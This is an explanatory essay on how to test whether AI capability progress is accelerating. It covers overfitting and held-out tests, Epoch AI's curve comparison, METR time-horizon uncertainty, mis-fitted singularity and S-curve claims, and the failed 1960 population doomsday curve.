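Success rates in company records depend on which tasks people choose to delegate, a weakness that fixed benchmarks avoid. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring jobs, which succeed 79% of the time, and inference-coding jobs, which succeed 25% of the time. The overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to four-fifths of the total, the rate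 rises to 68% with no change in the model. Monitoring did grow notably between January and August. Researchers also began delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which could lower the success rate and hide real progress.

Todd favours revenue as a measure because it is hard to game, but the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up, because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total. By his count, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with nine times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first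 year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

A chart of record-setting models can bend for a similar reason. If two companies improve along straight lines and the faster one overtakes the slower, the record gets steeper at the crossing and then follows a straight line again. Plotting each company separately would show this. For task records, OpenAI could weight every month's success rates by the mix of tasks in one fixed month, much as statistics offices price the same basket of goods from year to year.

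## Fitting several curves and testing them on held-out data

A curve can closely fit every past measurement and still predict the next ones badly. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit chance variation, such as one model's lucky results on a few tasks, and this distorts its forecast. Statisticians call the problem overfitting. An analyst can check for it by fitting each curve only to the earlier measurements and comparing its predictions with the later ones, called held-out data. In April 2026 Epoch AI used this method to test whether AI progress had accelerated.

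### How Epoch AI set up the test

The study used two existing measures and built two more with item response theory. The existing ones were ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The first new measure was a mathematics index that combined question-by-question results from competition problems and from FrontierMath, a benchmark of much harder problems. The second was an index based on WeirdML V2, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

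All four measures use roughly logarithmic scales, so a straight line means exponential growth and an upward bend means faster-than-exponential growth. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other parameters are fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | y = a + bt for each group | 4 |
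| Line with at most one break | slope may change once | 2 or 4 |
| Logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

On the time-horizon data, the exponential in this list means that the horizon in hours grows double-exponentially. The hyperbola goes to infinity at t₀ more steeply than ordinary hyperbolic growth, because the logarithm of the horizon is hyperbolic. The list has no S-curve, and Epoch AI did not let the smooth curves bend downwards, so a slowdown could have appeared only as a lower slope in one of the two broken-line curves.

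Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two gave the best score available each day, either as a staircase that jumps at each new record or as straight lines joining the records. Joining the records prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

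The test then imitated forecasting in real time. For time horizons, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the results of all later models. It added the next model, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the series. The initial cutoffs for the other measures ranged from June 2024 to January 2025, so that each curve had at least four or five points at the start.

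Epoch AI scored the predictions by their root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. It calculated this error for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose in advance to use the six-month error as the main test. Eight curves, four measures and four versions of the data make 128 combinations, so someone who picked the test afterwards could probably have found one that favoured a preferred curve.

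Finally, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether the curves' ranking changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

### A small version with real scores

The scores Epoch AI released in September 2026 are enough for a small version of the test. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, 11 models set a new ECI record. The table shows how closely three curves fit those records and how far they missed the four records set in the next six months. The last column uses an earlier cut-off, June 2024, which leaves five records to fit and two from the next six months to predict. All errors are in ECI points.

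| Curve | Fit to the 11 records up to GPT-5 | Next six months | Six months after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 3.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Quadratic | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Two lines | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

The quadratic fits the 11 records almost twice as well as the single line but predicts the next four about four times worse. Scores jumped when reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the quadratic fits that jump with a curve that keeps getting steeper. By GPT-5, the quadratic was rising about 25 points a year, while the actual record was still rising about 14 points a year.

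With the earlier cut-off, the quadratic predicts the held-out data best by a wide margin because it was already bending upwards when the jump came. The two-line curve had no reasoning models to fit yet, so it was the same as a single line and missed the jump completely. The ranking of the curves can therefore depend on the cut-off, so Epoch AI averaged the errors over many cut-offs.

### What Epoch AI found

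Progress on ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index had accelerated relative to a single straight line fitted to the data since 2023. The pair of lines performed best across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

This pattern is better evidence for a single step to a faster exponential than for growth that keeps speeding up, because each of the two lines is straight. But on any one of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

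On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies have not focused their recent training on problems that allow five attempts and no tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

A separate analysis shows that progress on WeirdML was not slow. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's scores into time horizons, measured in hours of human work as estimated by a language model, and finds that the horizon doubled about every 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimates rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.2 hours for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, and then to 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6. That is one doubling every 3.8 months before o1-preview and every 6.5 months after it. The uncertainty is large, but these figures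 don't suggest that reasoning models sped up progress on WeirdML.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

ECI and time horizons may also share the measurement faults described in *General capability*. If they do, their agreement would not count as independent evidence. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division of models is imperfect, because companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months that models began to produce reasoning text. The two lines show roughly when progress changed, but they can't separate the effects of these causes.

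### A hyperbola and an exponential fitted in different ways

An error in fitting can reverse a result. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a forum post written soon after METR measured GPT-5, borrowed a formula that physicists use for quantities that go to infinity at a critical point:

H = A / (t₁ − t)^q

Here H is the time horizon, t₁ is the date of the singularity, and q corresponds to a growth exponent of 1 + 1/q. With q at 1, the curve's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q gave a still lower error. The post concluded that the data favoured a singularity, on 6 November 2025 if q was 1, 6 May 2026 if it was 2 and 15 November 2026 if it was 3.

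A reader who checked the code found that it fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in hours. For the exponential, it fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimises errors in ratios. It then compared the two curves by their squared errors in hours, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

The rules give very different results for data that run from seconds to hours. If a curve predicts one second for a model whose measured horizon is two seconds, and one hour for a model whose measured horizon is two hours, both predictions are wrong by a factor of two, and the logarithmic rule treats them equally. The squared error in hours is 1 for the second prediction and less than a ten-millionth for the first. A log-fitted exponential is less accurate on the recent, long horizons because it also has to fit the early,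 short ones, so it scores poorly when errors are counted in hours.

When the reader fitted both curves in hours, the result reversed, with a total error of 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed and added a correction at the top of the post saying that there was "so far no experimental confirmation" of the idea.

Fitting both curves in hours makes the comparison fair, but a logarithmic scale is better suited to a claim about doubling times since 2019. The exponential refitted in hours doubles every 4.5 months and passes one hour in February 2025. Extended back to GPT-2 in 2019, it gives a horizon of about a twentieth of a second, which is roughly 40 times too short, but an error that small in hours barely affects the fit. The curve therefore describes the latest models but is hardly affected by the first four years of data. On a logarithmic scale,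 Kwa and colleagues had already found that a hyperbola fitted poorly.

Another weakness was that the post's early dates depended on an assumption. The fit kept improving as q rose, so the data favoured later singularities, and q at 5 would have put it in December 2027. The author ruled out values above 3, arguing that a singularity should follow within a few months of a one-month time horizon. The early dates have since passed. Claude Opus 4.5, released 18 days after the first of them, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and METR's update of 20 November 2026 still included work that models did worse than people.

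*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a satirical essay with working calculations, fits hyperbolas to five indicators, including a benchmark score and the price of running models, and tries many singularity dates for each. As the date moves further away, a hyperbola straightens into a line. For four of the indicators, the fit kept improving as the date receded, so the "best" date was just the last one tried. The fit peaked at a particular date, in 2034, only for the number of papers on "emergent" AI behaviour. An analyst who reports a singularity date should show that the fit gets worse for both earlier and later dates.

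### The same mistake in favour of a plateau

Comparing curves fitted on different scales can also make progress appear to be levelling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and its inflection point, 6 June 2025, had already passed. The S-curve minimised errors in the horizons themselves, while METR's line minimised errors in their logarithms, so Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair. They also note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and say they meant to offer a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

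The fitted data ended with a model released in November 2025, so later models provide a held-out test. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The forecast put that point in mid-2025, when the record horizon was about two hours, so its ceiling was roughly four or five hours. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or about seven on the lowest of METR's alternative estimates. Both figures are above the ceiling, so the forecast failed.

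Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the time horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the final one levels off. On this view, extending an exponential assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. They estimated the inflection points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecasts stay close to METR's until July 2026 and then plateau. This forecast is harder to check, because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models by then. However, METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, which counts against a general plateau.

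### Which models to include, and when to date them

Record-setting models show the limit of what is possible, but choosing only them also selects for lucky scores. A model that scores too high by chance can set a record that later models fail to beat, which makes progress look faster and then slower than it was. Including every release avoids that bias but adds another, because small, cheap models pull the average down and companies may release more of them in some years than in others. Epoch AI's list of main numbered releases is a compromise between the two approaches.

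The choice of date for each model also affects the fit. Analysts normally use the release date because it is public, but companies finish models earlier. A constant delay between completion and release shifts the curve without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay can look like acceleration. If a company finishes two models a year apart, and holds the first for six months and the second for two, the releases are eight months apart and progress appears 1.5 times as fast. Kwa and colleagues included estimated training dates among their robustness checks, which as a whole left their results largely unchanged. The completion date is better for studying feedback, because a company can use a finished model for research before releasing it.

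### Penalising extra parameters

Adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its best fit to past data, so analysts need some way to penalize extra parameters. Kwa and colleagues relied on judgement. They had only 12 leading models, and a straight line through the logarithms already explained at least 96% of the variation, so they thought more flexible curves would probably overfit.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a formula for the same purpose. For curves fitted by least squares it is

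BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, k is the number of fitted parameters and the lowest score wins. For the 11 ECI records above, each extra parameter costs 2.4 points. The single line scores 33, the quadratic 22 and the pair of lines 8. BIC correctly picks the pair of lines, but it also ranks the quadratic well ahead of the single line, which predicted the next six months much better. The penalty allows for the number of parameters and takes no account of how wildly a curve behaves outside the data.

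*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum post, used BIC to compare one straight line through METR's record-setting models with a line that breaks once. The broken line scored better, and generally still did in thousands of reruns that each left out a random fifth of the models. The date of the break was less certain. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in 20 fell at or before the start of 2023.

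Almost all of those estimates fall months before the release of o1-preview in September 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in ECI in April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterwards, and the break in METR's data in October 2024, with progress 40% faster. The acceleration is therefore better established than its date, and crediting it to reasoning models requires explaining why progress may have sped up before they were released. But when the forum post fitted separate lines to reasoning and other models, as Epoch AI later did, the result looked like good evidence that reasoning models were responsible. One possible explanation for an earlier acceleration is that companies had begun the same kind of reinforcement learning before they released models that reason at length.

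### What the analyst holds out

Held-out tests can measure different things depending on which data the analyst removes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) held out whole families of similar tasks, because a model's result on one task reveals a lot about its result on a near-copy. This tests the curve that relates task length to success, rather than the one that relates capability to time. The curve with a single slope shared by all models performed best, which suggests that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

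*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* confirmed this result on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, then improved on it by replacing the straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and those predicted worse. The shared curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

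Leading models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and late 2024, around when the trend appears to break, so the tasks may account for part of the acceleration. They can't explain the pace since then. The horizon rose from about 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about four doublings in 14 months, all after the flat stretch.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* built each growth curve into the statistical model and checked how well it predicted held-out individual results. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling scored almost the same. This test is easier than forecasting because the other results for the same AI stay in the data and largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve is assumed. Forecasts for future AIs depend much more on the curve, and the four curves gave very different forecasts.

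## How much data it takes to tell the curves apart

Growth with a constant doubling time and growth with shrinking doubling times look almost the same at first. The time it takes to tell them apart depends on how noisy the measurements are and how many models there are to measure.

Suppose one score doubles every four months, while another also takes four months to double the first time but 10% less time for each later doubling. After 12 months, the accelerating score is 30% ahead. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 to 8 hours, a factor of two either side of 4 hours, which is too wide to detect a 30% gap. The gap reaches a factor of two at month 17.

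In practice the comparison is harder, because the analyst doesn't know in advance that the steady doubling time is four months. The exponential that best fits the accelerating scores would grow faster than the steady one. The table assumes that a new model comes out every two months and lands exactly on the accelerating curve. The last column gives the largest distance between any model and the fitted exponential.

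| Months of data | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Doubling time of the fitted exponential | Its largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 3.6 months | 6% |
| 18 | 23 | 51 | 3.2 months | 21% |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 2.8 months | factor of 1.6 |
| 30 | 181 | 9,100 | 2.4 months | factor of 3.2 |

After two years, the original curves differ by more than a factor of six, but an exponential that doubles every 2.8 months still comes within a factor of 1.6 of every model on the accelerating curve.

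The scores fall above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle, and averaging over many models can reveal this pattern. Suppose each model has a twofold error bar and the errors are independent. An 80% chance of detecting the bend at the usual 5% significance level would then require almost 90 models per release date with 12 months of data, nine with 18 months, and one or two with 24 months.

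A detected bend would not show which accelerating curve progress is following. At month 24, a double exponential with the same first two doublings is only about a third below the hyperbolic curve, even though the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity 16 months later and the double exponential never does.

If both curves started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, they would reach 96 and 125 hours after one year, and about 770 and 5,000 hours after two. Observing that sixfold gap directly would be difficult because METR would need tasks that require between four and a half months and two and a half years of human work.

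### One model can change the verdict

The curves differ most at the recent end of the record, which has the fewest measurements. Lee gives rounded values for four models, taken from METR's chart after its March 2026 correction.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
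| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling time falls at every step, as it would on a hyperbolic curve, but the last value is very uncertain because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 5.3 hours, the last doubling time would be 7.3 months, about the same as METR's original long-run trend, and progress would appear to have slowed by half. At 66 hours, it would be 1.3 months, which might look like the start of an explosion.

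Those extremes somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 took the same tasks, so part of the error cancels in the ratio of their horizons. We can't tell how much cancels from the published intervals, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. Using the same resampled tasks for every model, and recomputing the doubling times for each resample, would give an interval for the acceleration itself.

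METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Measured from GPT-5's 3 hours, 8 hours implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, and 20 hours implies 2.2 months. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, the next model to take the lead, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It was announced two months after Opus 4.6, so that horizon fits any doubling time below about 4.8 months.

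The early doublings are hard to compare with the later ones for a different reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. About three of the doublings between GPT-4 and o1 fell in that range, so they took little extra ability. If so, the 6.3-month figure overstates how fast ability grew before o1, and the later speed-up was larger than the three doubling times suggest.

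The average pace over the whole record is much more certain. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and using the low or high end of the interval for Opus 4.6 changes that only to 5.5 or 3.5 months. A reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the results and found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Individual horizons were much less stable: accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

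If METR's stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too short, which would hide some of the acceleration. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

Noise on this scale also makes forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra put the middle 60% of her forecast for the end of the year between about 15 and 40 hours. That whole range lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so she could barely have used a measurement that uncertain to check whether she was right.

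### Four curves that fit equally well

A statistical analysis of all the individual task results can use more information than a line fitted to a few time horizons. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* analyzed the individual results, with data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Moss gave each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, much as the Epoch index does. A task's difficulty rose with the logarithm of the time it takes people, with a random amount added because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI. This random variation was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Each AI's ability depended on its release date, also with a random amount added, because models released on the same day can differ in ability.

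Moss varied only the curve that links ability to date. The straight line, quadratic, power law and curve with a ceiling fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The choice between them therefore depends almost entirely on the analyst's prior beliefs. The table gives the dates, with 95% intervals, at which a model would have a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length.

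| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Moss chose a horizon of 125 years as a possible threshold for the fully automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Moss's dates for a one-month horizon look late compared with METR's trend, apparently because Moss counted calendar months of about 730 hours. With Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a six-hour horizon in December 2025 would reach a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027.

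Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve is right. The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for one-month tasks and more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the times humans take to do the tasks as exact.

Moss fitted a curve with a mathematical singularity using a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and uses data to narrow or shift it. The range for the singularity's date barely changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about it. They were more informative about growth slower than exponential. The fitted power law bent upwards, which counts against such growth, but the curve with a ceiling fitted just as well because its slowdown could still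 lie ahead.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that there were data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models. The four scores were even closer than before, though no smooth curve fit the visible kink before mid-2024 well. Moss did not try a line with a break, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's comparison.

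The other argument in the replies was about reliability. Moss calculated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because very hard tasks pull down the average success rate at any given length. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave about 5 minutes where METR had 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's figure was low because it included tasks whose human times were only estimates, which add noise. Careful people analysing nearly the same results can therefore disagree more than tenfold about the level of a curve. This affects the curve's shape less, and Moss found that the shorter horizons delayed the 125-year forecasts by only one or two years.

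### The S-curve and the models that followed

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data with a ceiling of four or five hours, but newer measurements soon exceeded it. On 4 February 2026, five days before the date on their preprint, METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart with a horizon of about six hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is also above the ceiling. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

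The early inflection point, in June 2025, depended on a few measurements from that year, and METR later revised some of them. Much of the apparent slowdown came from the choice of tasks. On the original tasks, the horizon grew from 94 minutes for o3 in April to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of 6.7 months. On the enlarged suite of January 2026, the same two models scored 121 and 214 minutes, a doubling time of 4.5 months.

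Ge and colleagues rest their wider case on their two-part model, which deserves a separate hearing. Its equation is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r depend on the release date, and r counts only for models that reason. The argument is that base ability grew quickly while companies enlarged their models and training data, then began to level off as this became too expensive. Reasoning arrived at about that time and kept the total rising, but it will level off too.

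Ge and colleagues tested the idea by letting b and r follow either S-curves or exponentials. The mean squared error was 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials, which they took as a sign that S-curves were more plausible. But the version with exponentials could reproduce METR's simple exponential almost exactly by setting γ₂ close to zero, and METR's line had an error of only 340. The more flexible version did eight times worse than its own special case because the two-part models were fitted to successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored on horizons. The error of 2,875 is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

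Their theorem also makes a prediction that doesn't match the record. It multiplies together equally steep S-curves that level off one after another. Each curve contributes to growth until it levels off, so the growth rate falls each time one does. With two curves, the rate halves when the first flattens and drops to zero when the second does. The theorem therefore implies that doubling times on METR's chart should have got longer after reasoning models arrived, but they got shorter. The fitted version can avoid this conflict because reasoning starts at a definite date and may rise more steeply than base ability did, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

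METR's tasks could not test the plateau that the two-part model forecast for the second half of 2026, but evidence from Anthropic makes a general levelling off by autumn 2026 unlikely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and the latest models had finished training in September or October 2026. This evidence covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't rule out a plateau in time horizons.

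But continued growth wouldn't refute the general idea, because a third breakthrough could always add another S-curve. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't settle whether another breakthrough is coming. Anyone who uses the theory to forecast a plateau has to say beforehand what would count as a new breakthrough. Otherwise, they can postpone the plateau each time growth continues.

### Why a distant ceiling leaves no trace

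An S-curve starts out close to an exponential and falls below it by a percentage roughly equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is about 10% below the exponential, and it falls to half the exponential only at the inflection point. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, an analyst can therefore expect to detect the ceiling only when growth is already slowing.

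It is hard to predict the eventual limit from early growth in other fields too. At the start of an epidemic, the growth rate of infections depends on how many people each patient infects, and the size of the population barely matters. After 100 infections, growth is about 1% below the exponential in a town of 10,000 people and 0.01% below it in a city of a million. Doctors miss far more than 1% of cases, so early counts can't be used to tell the town from the city. A company whose sales of a new appliance double every year can't tell from the first thousand sales whether 50,000 or 5 million households will eventually buy one.

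METR says one reason it doesn't fit an S-curve to time horizons is that, with only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

If AI time horizons level off at one working year, or 2,000 hours, Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 0.6% of the ceiling, and its horizon would be 0.6% shorter than on a pure exponential. With a ceiling of 20,000 hours, the difference would be 0.06%. The straight line on METR's chart is therefore evidence only against ceilings close to the levels models have already reached, and it fits a ceiling of a month of work as well as one of a century.

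Knowledge from outside the series can sometimes indicate a curve's upper limit. An epidemiologist knows roughly how many people live in the town, and a benchmark designer knows the maximum score. For AI capability as a whole, the nearest equivalents are limits on electricity, chips, data and money, which an analyst can estimate without waiting for the curve to bend.

### Measurements that would separate the curves

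Adding harder tasks is the most direct way to narrow the intervals. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. METR typically has four people attempt each task, so 30 such tasks would cost almost a million dollars. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks that last several weeks, because some would have to leave their jobs.

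Testing each model on more new tasks also helps. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the random variation between attempts, and GPT-5 already gave the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. Its 228 tasks belong to about 80 families, and halving that error would take roughly four times as many families. More measurements of how long people take on the long tasks would reduce a separate error that repeated AI attempts don't affect.

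Even a perfect test would leave some scatter, because some models are better or worse than the trend for their date. Only measuring more models can average that out. Testing companies' unreleased models adds measurements at the recent end of the record, where they count most. METR's investigation of Anthropic included three such models, which were completed in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

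Including the unreleased models changed the apparent shape of the curve as well as the estimated pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks this reading fails once the unreleased models are included, which also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Like the argument from Opus 4.6, this one depends on a few recent points, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio between the pace before and after October 2025 also fits a single switch to a faster exponential. To show that growth was still accelerating, METR would have to find a higher rate in the second half of that year than in the first.

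Generation times, meaning how long each model takes to help build its successor, would provide evidence that capability scores can't, because a mathematical singularity requires these times to keep getting shorter. They are also much easier to measure precisely. If the first generation took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the first four would take 6, 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4 months. The fourth would be about seven weeks shorter than the first, a difference a company could measure to the day from its own records.

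The dates published so far are too coarse to tell the curves apart. Three training runs that finished between July and October could be anywhere from days to three months apart. Companies also run projects in parallel, so two models may finish a month apart even though neither helped build the other. A usable record would give the day researchers began working with each model, which later models it helped develop, and the day those models took over its work.

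## Earlier accelerating curves and what happened next

Some forecasts that used a curve with a mathematical singularity are now old enough to check. The best known is about world population, and its date passed in November 2026. Forecasts of AI progress are much more recent, but several have already been wrong, some because they predicted faster progress than occurred and others because they predicted slower progress.

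### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in the *Science* paper *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Population biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which gives an S-curve. That works for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can deal better with natural hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

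dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the power law with a growth exponent of 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of the singularity. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t as the calendar year. The growth exponent is about 2.01, so each doubling of the population roughly doubles its growth rate. Each doubling also takes about half of the time left before the singularity. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, and the date had an error range of five and a half years either way.

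The paper was partly a joke. The predicted doomsday date was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards and found that the first person would have lived 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as they understood it. Their serious purpose was to argue for halving the birth rate.

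The table compares the formula with the actual population.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

One day before the singularity, the formula gives 62 trillion people, which would leave each of them about two square metres of land.

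The forecast did well for three decades. It came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Stuart Umpleby's 1987 check in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". World population fell behind the curve around 1993 or 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. The formula sets the rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.55% in 1963 and 2.3% in 1984. The real rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes, and then declined, so by 1984 at the latest the population was growing more slowly than the formula required. Its size stayed close to the curve for another decade because the rapid growth of the 1960s had put it ahead. An analyst comparing AI scores with a curve could miss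 a similar departure by checking only the level of the scores and not their doubling time.

### Why the population curve failed

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Nobody knew in 1960 that population growth was about to peak.

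In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains that population growth accelerated in recent centuries mostly because death rates fell, especially among children. Once most children survived, that source of acceleration ran out. People also began to want fewer children, and surveys in most countries now find that they want about two. Ediev adds that the biological limit on births per woman would have stopped hyperbolic growth anyway.

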